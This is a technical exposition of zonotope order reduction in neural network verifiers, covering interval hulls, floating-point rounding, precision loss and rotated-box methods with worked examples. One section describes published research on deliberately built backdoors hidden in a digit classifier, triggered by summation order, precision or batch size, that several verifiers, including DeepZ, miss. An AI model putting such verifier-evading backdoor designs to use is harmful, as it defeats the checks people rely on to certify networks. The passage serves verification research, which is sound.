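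The verifier can enclose the set of points W·diag(b)β, where each β_j lies in [-1, 1], in a new box with half-widths |W|b. Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is sound because the i-th coordinate of W·diag(b)β is at most Σ_j |W_ij| b_j in absolute value. One vector still stores the half-widths, but the new box loses the correlations between the new coordinates.

The alternative is to append the columns of W·diag(b) to the generator matrix. This is exact, but it restores up to n columns, which are generally dense when the layer is fully connected. Computing them takes little computation, since each is a column of W multiplied by one number. The extra work comes in the following layers, where the verifier has to multiply each of these columns by a weight matrix.

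Suppose b = (1, 1) and a layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs. The exact image has generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) and is a diamond with area 8. The half-widths |W|b are (2, 2), which give a square with area 16. If the next layer adds the two coordinates, the verifier computes the true range, [−2, 2], from the diamond but gets [−4, 4] from the square.

For the layer with 65,536 activations, b takes up about 0.26 MB at 4 bytes per number. A dense matrix with as many columns would take up 17 GB. If the next layer is a convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 64 output channels, each entry of b affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 outputs, so a sparse matrix holds about 38 million numbers, which take up 150 MB plus the space for their positions. After another such convolution, each original entry affects up to 1,600 outputs, and the numbers take up about 420 MB.

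A verifier can also combine the two options. The correlation layers of Mirman and colleagues turn selected entries of b into ordinary generators before an affine layer and leave the others in the vector. One variant selects the k neurons with the largest upper bounds, and another selects neurons at regular intervals. These layers don't affect the network's computation. The conversion leaves the set unchanged but makes the analysis of the next layer more precise. The designer decides how many columns to add this way.

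The name "hybrid zonotope" also has a second meaning, unrelated to storing a box as a vector. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* uses it for a union of up to exponentially many constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose noise symbols must also satisfy linear equations. This representation can describe a ReLU network exactly, but it leads to a mixed-integer program and so far scales only to small networks.

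### Rounding inside the verifier

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic. Rounding each result to the nearest floating-point number can make δ too small, so that the reduced zonotope excludes reachable points.

In single precision, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so 1 + 2⁻²⁴ lies exactly halfway and rounds to 1. Suppose one generator to be replaced has an entry of 1 in coordinate i and a thousand others have an entry of 2⁻²⁴ there. Adding the small entries to 1 one at a time leaves the sum at 1, while the true δ_i is about 1.00006. The box is therefore too narrow by about 0.00006, which can produce a false certificate if the margin is close to 0.

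Rounding every addition upwards fixes this. If the running total is at least the true partial sum, it remains so after we add the next absolute value and round up. By induction, the final total is at least δ_i. In the example it comes to about 1.00012, so the hull is slightly wider than it would be in exact arithmetic.

The generator entries also contain rounding errors from earlier layers, which DeepZ covers with its interval coefficients. Singh and colleagues round the slope and the error term of the ReLU outwards in the same way. They also add error values because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. With interval coefficients [α, β], a sound reduction takes the larger of |α| and |β| for each entry and adds these values up, again rounding upwards. If other numerical errors shift coordinate i by at most e_i, adding e_i to the box's δ_i covers them too.

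### Rounding in the deployed network

If the verifier rounds carefully, its result holds for the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs may differ from that function's. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such rounding errors to find false certificates from two verifiers.

The problem also affects verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that intervals computed with outward rounding can miss a possible output of the deployed network if the order of its additions is unknown or varies. The same holds for zonotopes with the extra error terms that DeepZ uses. Interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier uses the same order of operations and number format as the deployed network.

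Their experiments exploit this gap by hiding backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. One backdoor depends on a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0, which switches on the malicious behaviour. All ten verifier configurations tested, including DeepZ, missed this backdoor and a second one that detects whether the network runs in single or double precision. The network with the second backdoor classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

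DeepZ did catch a similar backdoor in which the correct sum was 2. Szász and colleagues regard this as luck and suggest that wider intervals may explain it. That explanation is consistent with the spacing of double-precision values, which are 2 apart just above 2⁵³. Widening by one rounding step is therefore enough to get from 2 to 0, but far too little to get from 512 to 0.

These networks were deliberately built to be malicious, and none of the eight software and hardware settings in the study triggered the 512-ones backdoor. Changing the batch size was enough to trigger another backdoor. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, the network with that backdoor had an accuracy of 0.11% on images processed one at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten.

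Ordinary networks seem much less prone to false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact rational arithmetic to bound how fast the margin can change as the input moves. On three normally trained image classifiers running in single precision, he found false certificates only for perturbations of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none for test images at the standard perturbation sizes of 0.141 to 0.3 in Euclidean distance.

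Murray then added biases of a million or more to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer. In real arithmetic this has almost no effect, but the large intermediate values magnify the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. An attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On the modified CIFAR-10 network, which classifies small colour photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The attack does not find every counterexample, so these are minimum counts.

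Murray lists DeepZ among the verifiers that are sound for a network's floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues conclude that it isn't. They disagree partly about what a verifier may assume. Murray considers execution in a known format under standard rounding rules, while Szász and colleagues require a guarantee for every precision and order of operations that a deployment might use. This difference doesn't easily explain the backdoor with 512 ones, because that backdoor works within double precision and DeepZ's error terms are meant to allow for reordered sums.

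Accounting for rounding can also reduce precision. Murray measured this for GPUPoly, a verifier that bounds neurons by linear expressions. For networks running in double precision, its certified accuracy was the same as in real arithmetic. For single precision, it fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.09% to 96.73% on handwritten digits, even though Murray used a lenient rounding allowance. GPUPoly does not use zonotopes, so these figures do not apply directly to DeepZ.

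Another approach is to analyse the program code, but program verifiers struggle with neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight program verifiers on 912 problems. Without added models of the mathematical library, CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, and 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave no incorrect verdicts but solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. PeSCo declared ten false properties true.

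Murray's method computes a limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the input region, and certifies an input only if the margin is large enough to cover that movement as well. In single precision, it retained at least 98.3% of its real-arithmetic certified accuracy on four of five image classifiers, and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. It certified no inputs on the networks with inflated biases at the standard perturbation sizes. A zonotope verifier could apply the same test to its final margin bound, with or without order reduction, if it had a rounding limit valid for its whole input set.

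## How much precision the interval hull loses

Replacing generators with their interval hull keeps the range of each individual neuron the same. The verifier loses precision later, when a layer adds or subtracts neurons whose values depended on the same noise symbols. The size of the loss depends on that layer's weights and the replaced generators.

### The loss in a given direction

Let R be the set of generators that the hull replaces. They add Σ_{j in R} |g_ij| to the half-width of neuron i. The hull adds the same amount, δ_i, so the neuron's range doesn't change. If a ReLU layer follows directly, it has the same unstable neurons, and DeepZ gives them the same slopes. Comparing the neurons' ranges before and after a reduction therefore doesn't show how much precision the reduction loses.

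A neuron in the next affine layer computes w·x plus a bias, where w is its row of weights. The margin has the same form. The replaced generators contribute Σ_{j in R} |w·g_j| to the half-width of w·x, while the hull contributes Σ_i |w_i| δ_i. The reduction therefore lowers the lower bound, and raises the upper bound, by

loss(w) = Σ_i |w_i| δ_i − Σ_{j in R} |w·g_j|.

Since δ_i is itself a sum over the replaced generators, each generator g has its own share of the loss:

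Σ_i |w_i g_i| − |Σ_i w_i g_i|.

Let P be the sum of the positive products w_i g_i, and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The generator's share of the loss is P + N − |P − N|, or twice the smaller of P and N. It is zero if all the non-zero products have the same sign, and otherwise it measures how much cancellation is lost by taking the hull. An axis-aligned generator has only one non-zero entry, so nothing can cancel and the loss is zero for every w, while any other generator loses precision for some w.

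### A worked example

Suppose a zonotope in two dimensions has the generators (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). Three of them come from the earlier two-input network. The margin vector is w = (1, −1), and the margin at the centre is 3.2. The dot products of w with the generators are 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their absolute values add up to 2.8, so the lower bound on the margin is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4 and the verifier certifies the region.

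Reducing this zonotope to order 2 with Girard's score keeps (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) and replaces the other three generators with their interval hull, which has δ = (0.3, 0.7). The half-width of the margin is now 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 3.0, so the lower bound falls to 0.2, which is still enough for a proof. The reduced zonotope has four generators instead of five.

If the hull replaces all five generators, δ is (2.3, 1.7) and the lower bound is 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8, so the proof fails even though the network and the input region are the same. Of the 1.2 lost, replacing (1, 0.5) accounts for 1.0 and replacing (0.2, 0.1) for 0.2. Replacing the other three generators loses nothing in this direction.

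### What Girard's score leaves out

If no entry of w exceeds 1 in absolute value, a generator's loss is at most twice its Girard score, ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞. This is because the entry of g with the largest absolute value contributes to either P or N, so the other sum can contain only the remaining entries. In two dimensions, for every generator, some such w attains this limit.

The score does not depend on w, however, and the actual loss does:

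| Generator | Girard's score | Loss for w = (1, −1) | Loss for w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If a verifier only uses the margin for w = (1, −1), it should replace (1, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.1) with their interval hull. This also leaves four generators, and the lower bound stays at 0.4. Girard's method instead keeps (1, −0.5), because its score ranks that generator among the most important. But if a later calculation uses w = (1, 1), replacing these three loosens the bound by 1.2, compared with 0.2 for Girard's choice.

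*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses the same quantity to choose how to reduce each generator before the next linear map. It defines the wrapping cost of a generator g under the next map M as ‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁, which is the loss above summed over the rows of M. The method compares this with the loss from absorbing the generator, which means stretching some of the remaining generators until they cover it, and picks the option with the smaller loss. In tests on models of nonlinear physical systems, it gave tighter sets than the established methods on almost all benchmarks, and took about 10% longer on average than the best established method. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, probably because the next map was hard to predict there.

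They did not test it on neural networks. A network verifier knows the next weight matrix exactly, so prediction should be less of a problem for a single layer. Computing the score of every generator takes about twice as many multiplications as passing all the generators through that layer. The score also counts every neuron equally, although extra width does no harm at a neuron whose ReLU outputs 0 anyway. Krsmanović and colleagues suggest taking M from the property to be proved instead. For a classifier, the rows of M would be the margin vectors. This gives the exact loss after the last ReLU layer, but in earlier layers the slopes of the later ReLUs also matter, and those slopes depend on ranges the verifier has not yet computed.

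### Growth with the width of the layer

In wide layers the hull can destroy much more cancellation. Suppose w and the replaced generators have n entries each, and every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. For each generator, Σ_i |w_i g_i| is exactly n. The product w·g is a sum of n random signs, which is roughly normal with standard deviation √n, so its absolute value averages about √(2n/π). A hull of all the generators therefore widens the range of w·x by a factor of about

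n / √(2n/π) = √(πn/2).

At n = 1,000, a generator contributes about 25 to the half-width before the reduction and 1,000 after it, so the range becomes about 40 times as wide. The number of generators does not affect this ratio, because it multiplies both half-widths.

Replacing only some of the generators can still widen the range considerably. If the hull replaces a tenth of these generators, the range becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 times as wide. In practice the replaced generators are usually smaller than the kept ones, which reduces the loss, but many small losses can still add up. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives this accumulation as the reason Girard's method, which gathers many small generators along fixed axes, tends to be conservative.

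If the weights are normally distributed instead of ±1, the factor is √(2n/π), or about 25 at n = 1,000. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves a matching result for networks without activation functions whose weights are independent normal variables with mean 0. With two layers, the ratio of the exact output range's width to the width from layer-by-layer intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For a hidden layer of 500 neurons, the ratio is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide, as the formula predicts. Scaling down all the weights does not change the ratio, because both ranges shrink by the same factor.

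These calculations describe random weights, and trained networks may differ in either direction:

- Training may give most of the products w_i g_i the same sign. Little then cancels, and the hull loses little. Training with interval bounds encourages this, because it penalises wide boxes.
- A few large products may dominate the sum. If 10 of 1,000 products have size 1 and the others have size 0.01, with random signs, the factor is about 8 instead of 40.
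- In a convolution, w is non-zero only on a small patch, so n is the number of entries where w and the generator overlap, and not the width of the layer.
- Training for robustness without interval bounds may teach the network to cancel perturbations. In this case |w·g| is smaller than for random weights while Σ_i |w_i g_i| need not be, and the factor can exceed √(πn/2). It has no upper limit, because w·g can be zero.

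The square-root formula is therefore a reference point for dense layers without special structure, but it cannot predict the certified accuracy of a particular trained network.

### How the loss compounds

Precision lost in one layer can worsen the approximation of the next ReLU. Suppose the quantity with centre 3.2 in the five-generator example is the input to a hidden neuron rather than a margin. Without reduction, its range is [0.4, 6.0], so the neuron is stable and its ReLU is exact. A full hull widens the range to [−0.8, 7.2]. The DeepZ rule then gives a slope of 0.9 and an error term of μ = 0.36, which adds a new generator to the zonotope.

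The lower slope also weakens later cancellation. Suppose another neuron has the same noise symbols with the same coefficients and remains stable. Subtracting one neuron from the other would remove those symbols if both slopes were 1, but with a slope of 0.9 on one side, a tenth of each coefficient remains.

For a neuron with centre m and half-width r, where r > |m|, the error term is

μ = (r² − m²) / (4r).

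With m = 3.2, doubling r from 4 to 8 raises μ from 0.36 to 1.68. Wider ranges thus make more neurons unstable and increase the error at neurons that were already unstable.

In a layer of 1,000 neurons whose centres are spread evenly between −10 and 10, about 100 neurons are unstable if every half-width is 1. If the hull has replaced a tenth of the generators in the random model, the half-widths are about 4.9 and about 490 neurons are unstable. The average error term among the unstable neurons also rises by a factor of 4.9, so the ReLU layer adds about 24 times as much total error. Real centres are not evenly spread, so these figures only illustrate how a moderate loss can grow within one layer.

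Repeated reduction loses more precision. After an affine layer has mixed the hull's coordinates, a later reduction that replaces its generators enlarges a set that was already too large. Researchers in dynamical systems call this build-up the wrapping effect. For random networks without activation functions, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* shows that the ratio of exact to computed interval width falls exponentially with depth. With four layers and a minimum layer width of 500, the computed intervals are at least about 320 times as wide as the exact ones. That result assumes a box at every layer, so a verifier that keeps most of its generators should lose less.

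### Why the final bound can still improve

The DeepZ rule is not monotonic, so a wider input range can rule out some outputs that a narrower one allows. For example, the input-output pair (z, y) = (1, 0.5) is allowed for the range [−1, 1] but not for [−1, 2].

This can turn a failed proof into a successful one. Take two neurons h1 and h2 whose zonotope has the generators (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The next layer computes z = h1 − h2 plus a bias that places the centre of z at −1. The margin is

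ReLU(z) − z/3 + 0.05,

where a second neuron with a large bias carries z unchanged through the ReLU layer. The margin is smallest at z = 0, where it equals 0.05, so the network is robust.

Without reduction, z has half-width 2 and range [−3, 1]. The slope is 1/4, so the verifier's only lower bound on the ReLU is ReLU(z) ≥ z/4. This bounds the margin below by −z/12 + 0.05, which falls to about −0.03 at z = 1, so the proof fails. A full hull has δ = (2, 1), which gives z a half-width of 3 and the range [−4, 2]. The slope rises to 1/3, the terms in z cancel, and the lower bound is 0.05, so the proof succeeds with two generators instead of three. The upper bound loosens from 1.05 to about 1.38, but the proof uses only the lower bound.

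The improvement comes from the new slope, which the verifier can choose without reduction, so it is a reason to choose slopes more carefully rather than to reduce. Müller and colleagues give the error term for every slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1/3 on the original range [−3, 1], the lower bound is also 0.05. If a verifier uses the same slopes with and without reduction, the reduced set always contains the unreduced one, because a wider range can only widen each error band and affine layers preserve containment. In that case, reduction cannot tighten the bounds.

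### Published bounds on the reduction error

The loss formula gives the loss in one direction w, and the Hausdorff distance summarizes the loss over all directions. When one set contains another, the Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point of the larger set to the smaller set. For a zonotope and its reduced version, it equals the largest value of loss(w) over all w with Euclidean length 1. Reduction can therefore lower the margin bound for w by at most ‖w‖₂ times this distance.

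Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, bound the distance between any zonotope and its interval hull. The distance is at most twice the Euclidean length of the vector found by taking the absolute value of every generator entry, setting each generator's largest entry to 0 and adding the resulting vectors. To prove this, they choose the noise symbols for any given point in the hull so that each scaled generator matches that generator's contribution to the point in the coordinate where its absolute value is largest. In every other coordinate, the two can differ by at most twice the absolute value of the generator's entry.

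For the five generators above, the sum is (0, 1.2) and the bound is 2.4, while the actual distance is about 1.07. Since w = (1, −1) has length √2, the loss in the margin is at most 2.4√2 ≈ 3.4. The actual loss is 1.2. The theorem's bound is valid, but it is too loose here to show whether the proof would still succeed.

The theorem holds for any system. It links Girard's score to a geometric guarantee because the entries left in each generator add up to its score. The adaptive method built on it replaces generators from lowest score to highest until the bound reaches a small fixed fraction of the diagonal of the zonotope's box. This lets the zonotope's order vary with the shape of the set. For a classifier, however, the margin may be much smaller than the diagonal, so an error that is a small fraction of the diagonal can still be too large.

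*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler bound, the Euclidean length of δ. For the last three generators of the example, this is 0.76, compared with 0.4 from the 2021 theorem. The bound is positive even for generators along the axes, where the interval hull loses no precision. The paper's algorithm adds up the bounds from successive reductions and raises the order whenever the total would exceed its error limit. The sum works because the system is linear and the algorithm does not pass the reduced set through further maps. In a neural network, a weight matrix can magnify an earlier error, and a wider range can change the ReLU approximation, so adding up the errors from each layer would not give a valid bound on the total error.

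A verifier could also search for a better enclosure than the interval hull. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) reduces the order by minimising an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance, and demonstrates this in two dimensions. Müller and colleagues estimate that containment checks of this kind take at least O(p⁶) time in p dimensions, and consider them intractable above about 50 dimensions.

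### How many generators a close approximation needs

The √n loss comes from using a box, and other sets with few generators can do much better. In 1989, Jean Bourgain, Joram Lindenstrauss and Vitali Milman proved that the number of line segments needed to approximate a zonotope to a fixed accuracy grows only slightly faster than the dimension, however many generators the original has. The result also covers zonoids, the shapes that zonotopes can approximate arbitrarily closely. A zonotope with very many generators could therefore be reduced to one whose order grows slowly with n, with a small error in every direction.

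A verifier cannot easily use this result. It applies to a fixed accuracy, and higher accuracy needs more segments, so it does not guarantee a good approximation at order 1 or 2. A close approximation may also leave out part of the original. If it covers at least 95% of the original's width in every direction, enlarging it by a little over 5% makes it sound, but the verifier must be certain that it covers that much. Müller and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. The interval hull avoids this problem because its containment proof holds for every set of generators.

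### What interval analysis cannot prove

A verifier that keeps only a box after every operation is doing interval analysis, which has proven limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. The network's output should be negative around −2 and 2 and positive around 0, for every radius below 1. They prove that interval analysis cannot verify this for any feed-forward ReLU network.

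Their proof starts from the fact that f is 0 at the class boundaries, −1 and 1, because it is continuous and changes sign there. They then show that whenever a network takes the same value at several points, the output of interval analysis includes that value for some box strictly inside the hull of those points. Here, the computed output includes 0 for some interval strictly between −1 and 1. The true output on that interval is positive, but the verifier fails to prove it.

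One network that solves the task is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. On [−r, r], interval analysis bounds each ReLU output by [0, r] and gets a lower bound of 1 − 2r. It therefore certifies the middle point only for radii below 0.5. With a zonotope, the two ReLU inputs are rε and −rε, and both neurons have a slope of 1/2. The terms in ε cancel when the verifier adds the outputs, and the lower bound is 1 − r, which is exact. Around −2 and 2, all neurons are stable for radii below 1. The zonotope verifier thus certifies all three points at every radius below 1, and the impossibility result does not extend to zonotopes.

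Replacing the zonotope after the ReLU layer with its interval hull undoes this. The zonotope's generators are (r/2, −r/2), (r/4, 0) and (0, r/4). The last two lie along the axes, so the hull loses no precision on them, but replacing (r/2, −r/2) loses r in the direction w = (−1, −1), and the lower bound falls to 1 − 2r. The hull has one fewer generator than the zonotope, but in this network it halves the certified radius of the middle point.

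Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit for networks with one hidden layer that holds even at radii short of the class boundary. When points are spaced 2 apart and alternate in class, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. The limit starts at 9 points for α = 0.5 and at 25 points for α = 0.1. Networks with one hidden layer that are robust at these radii do exist, so the limit comes from the interval analysis.

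Neither theorem rules out interval proofs for deeper networks at a fixed radius. The three-point result applies only when proofs are required at every radius below 1. An earlier theorem, which the paper cites, shows that for any continuous function there is a network close to it whose interval bounds are also nearly exact. For the three points, some network therefore allows interval proofs at every radius up to, for example, 0.99. Neither theorem covers verifiers that keep some generators and put the rest in a box.

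## Measurements on random zonotopes and the case for rotated boxes

An interval hull is loose when the generators it replaces run diagonally to the axes. A verifier can often get a tighter enclosure by changing coordinates first, so that the sides of the box line up with the generators. Researchers in control theory have compared several ways of choosing the new coordinates, mostly on random, low-dimensional zonotopes.

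### A box in other coordinates

Let A be an invertible n × n matrix. The verifier multiplies the zonotope Z by A⁻¹, takes the interval hull (IH) of the result, and multiplies by A to return to the original coordinates:

Z_red = A · IH(A⁻¹Z)

The hull contains A⁻¹Z, so Z_red contains Z for every choice of A. If δ is the vector of the hull's half-widths, the new generators are the columns of A·diag(δ), which are parallel to the columns of A. When those columns are perpendicular, Z_red is a rotated box. Otherwise it is a skewed box, called a parallelotope. The verifier can also keep some generators and apply this step only to the rest, as it does with the axis-aligned hull.

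The zonotope with generators (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.1) has an axis-aligned hull with half-widths of 1.6 in both coordinates, so the hull's area is 3.2² = 10.24. After a rotation by 45°, the first two generators lie along one axis and the third along the other. The half-widths are then 1.5√2 and 0.1√2, which gives an area of 4 × 1.5√2 × 0.1√2 = 1.2. This equals the area of the zonotope, because every generator is parallel to a side of the rotated box. The rotated box therefore loses no precision and still reduces the number of generators from three to two.

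The rotated box takes more memory than the axis-aligned box because it generally needs a dense matrix instead of a vector of half-widths. The axis-aligned box loses this advantage once the verifier propagates it exactly through a fully connected layer.

### Choosing the matrix

The earliest of these methods, which Matthias Althoff proposed in 2010, uses n of the zonotope's generators as the columns of A. The hull adds no over-approximation for those generators, because they lie along its sides. An exhaustive search tries every combination and keeps the one whose hull has the smallest volume. For 36 generators in six dimensions, there are about 1.9 million combinations, and Kopetzki and colleagues report an average of 556 seconds per zonotope. For the earlier layer of 1,000 neurons and 5,784 generators, there are more than 10^1,000 combinations. A faster variant searches only among the n +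 8 longest generators.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the generators are most spread out. These are the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, and they become the columns of A. A is then orthogonal, so its inverse is its transpose and the verifier doesn't have to invert a matrix. For the layer with 5,784 generators, computing GGᵀ takes up to 5.8 billion multiplications, and so does rotating the generators. Each step therefore takes about as much computation as passing the zonotope through one affine layer, and computing the eigenvectors takes additional time.

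Xie and Alanwar prove, in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, that PCA minimises an upper bound on the volume of the rotated hull. Suppose the hull replaces m generators, and let S be GGᵀ for those generators alone. Along a unit vector p, the hull's half-width is Σ_j |p·g_j|, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to √(m pᵀSp). The volume is therefore at most

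(2√m)ⁿ √(Π_i p_iᵀSp_i),

where p₁, …, p_n are the directions of the rotated axes. Hadamard's inequality says that the product of the diagonal entries of a matrix like S is never smaller than its determinant. A rotation doesn't change the determinant, and the two are equal when the rotated matrix is diagonal, which is what the eigenvectors achieve.

A minimal upper bound does not guarantee a minimal volume. For example, the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) give a zonotope of area 4.8 and an axis-aligned hull of area 4.84. But the short diagonal generator turns the eigenvectors of GGᵀ by 45°, so the PCA hull has area 8.8. The PCA hull also widens the range of each neuron from [−1.1, 1.1] to [−2.1, 2.1], whereas an axis-aligned hull never changes these ranges. The rotation preserves soundness but can reduce precision, contrary to Xie and Alanwar's remark that applying it is never harmful.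 They note in their proof that the bound does not establish which of the two reduced sets is smaller.

The example matters for reduction directly after a ReLU layer, because a rotated hull generally loses precision on the axis-aligned generators that the layer has just added. The wider ranges are less of a problem before a ReLU, because the verifier can compute and store the ranges before reducing, then use them to choose the slopes. The stored ranges remain valid for every value the network can produce.

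PCA methods for zonotopes have more than one source. Xie and Alanwar cite Yang and Scott's *A comparison of zonotope order reduction techniques* (2018) for methods that follow a set's dominant directions.

Kopetzki and colleagues also tried clustering the generators into n groups by direction, treating g and −g as the same. Their algorithm represents each group by the line that minimises the sum of squared distances to its generators, and these n lines give the columns of A. The result depends on a random start, so they run the algorithm ten times and keep the smallest result. Two of the lines can be almost parallel, which makes A nearly singular and can produce a very large hull.

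The optimisation method searches directly for the smallest parallelotope that contains the zonotope. A parallelotope with generator matrix C has volume 2ⁿ|det C|, and it contains the zonotope if the absolute values in every row of C⁻¹G add up to at most 1. The solver starts from the PCA result and reduces |det C| subject to this constraint. The problem is not convex, so the solver may return a parallelotope that is not the smallest. In 15 dimensions it took between 24 and 64 seconds, compared with at most 0.04 seconds for PCA.

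### Measuring the volume

Kopetzki and colleagues score a reduction by the n-th root of the volume ratio:

R = (volume of Z_red / volume of Z)^(1/n)

Taking the root turns the ratio into an average stretch per dimension. If Z_red is the original enlarged by a factor of 2 in every direction, R is 2 in any number of dimensions.

Unlike the volume of Z_red, the volume of Z is hard to compute. The exact formula is 2ⁿ times the sum of |det| over all sets of n generators. In the 45° example there are three pairs of generators, with determinants 0, −0.2 and −0.1, so the area is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A zonotope with 100 generators in ten dimensions requires about 17 trillion determinants.

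*Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies* (Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos, 2019) estimates the volume by random sampling instead. This took about nine and a half hours for a zonotope with 200 generators in 100 dimensions. *Volesti* (2020), which describes an R package for such estimates, puts the practical limit at about 10 dimensions for exact ratios and about 100 for estimated ones.

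### Results on random zonotopes

For each combination of dimension and order, Kopetzki and colleagues generated 100 zonotopes. Each generator had a uniformly random direction and, in the results they report, a random length between 0 and 100. They reduced every zonotope to order 1, which means that no method kept any of the original generators. Their average scores in low dimensions were:

| Dimension, order | Box | PCA | Clustering | Optimisation | Exhaustive search |
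|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, order 2 | 1.647 | 1.374 | 1.302 | 1.122 | 1.099 |
| 3, order 6 | 1.329 | 1.283 | 1.315 | 1.203 | 1.178 |
| 6, order 2 | 2.108 | 1.708 | 1.903 | 1.333 | 1.258 |
| 6, order 6 | 1.666 | 1.586 | 2.472 | 1.389 | 1.446 |

The differences in volume are larger than the scores suggest, because each score is the n-th root of a volume ratio in n dimensions. In three dimensions, the box's score of 1.647 means about 4.5 times the original volume, and exhaustive search's 1.099 means about 1.3 times. In six dimensions, the box's 2.108 means 88 times the original volume, PCA's 1.708 means 25 times, and exhaustive search's 1.258 means 4 times. The paper's text describes the box method's results in low dimensions as 1 to 2 times the original volume, but those figures are n-th roots.

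Clustering had the least reliable results. In six dimensions at order 6 its median score was 1.932, but its worst was 21.8. PCA's worst score in the same setting was 1.65.

From ten dimensions upwards, the original volume was too expensive to compute, so the paper compares each method with the axis-aligned box instead. A score below 1 means a smaller volume than the box's:

| Dimension, order | PCA | Optimisation | Search among n + 8 longest |
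|---|---|---|---|
| 10, order 5 | 0.933 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| 15, order 5 | 0.930 | 0.848 | 0.956 |
| 15, order 10 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 1.148 |
| 15, order 300 | 0.999 | 0.990 | – |
| 60, order 10 | 0.924 | – | – |

At order 10 in 15 dimensions, the PCA hull has about 61% of the box's volume and the optimised parallelotope about 19%. The restricted search does worse than the box, even though it takes almost six minutes per zonotope. Above 20 dimensions, only the box and PCA finished in a feasible time.

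In 60 dimensions, a score of 0.924 means that the PCA hull has less than 1% of the box's volume, since 0.924⁶⁰ ≈ 0.009. However, this entry may have the wrong order label. Between 10 and 15 dimensions, PCA's score hardly changes at a fixed order. The scores for 60 dimensions at orders 10, 15 and 30 are 0.924, 0.963 and 0.976, which nearly repeat the scores for 15 dimensions at orders 5, 10 and 15 (0.930, 0.968 and 0.978). If the labels should read 5, 10 and 15, PCA's score at order 10 is 0.963 and its hull has about 10% of the box's volume, so PCA is still better than the box, but by much less.

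### Why the advantage fades at high order

PCA helps only if the generators favour some directions over others. A few random generators do so by chance. As their number grows, the directions even out and GGᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which has no preferred axes. For generators of equal length in high dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ is about 34 times the smallest at order 2, but only 1.26 times at order 300. Xie and Alanwar also expect only a modest gain when the eigenvalues are nearly equal.

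As the order grows, the zonotope approaches a ball. The smallest parallelotope around a ball is a cube, and every rotation of the cube fits equally well, so at high order even a perfect choice of A gains almost nothing over the standard axes. In three dimensions, a cube around a ball scores 1.24. The scores in the first table approach this value from both sides. Between orders 2 and 6, the box improves from 1.647 to 1.329, while exhaustive search worsens from 1.099 to 1.178.

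Chalkis and colleagues measured how loose the PCA hull is in higher dimensions, using estimated volumes of random zonotopes with orders from about 5 to 50. Their scores are close to those of a cube around a ball:

| Dimension | PCA hull of random zonotopes | Cube around a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.79–1.90 | 1.82 |
| 15 | 2.02–2.17 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 2.28–2.29 | 2.40 |
| 30 | 2.84–2.91 | 2.86 |

The scores rise with the dimension but show no clear trend with the order. An enclosure can therefore have a relative score of 0.97 against the box while both are very loose. In 30 dimensions, a score of 2.91 means that the enclosure has almost 10^14 times the original volume.

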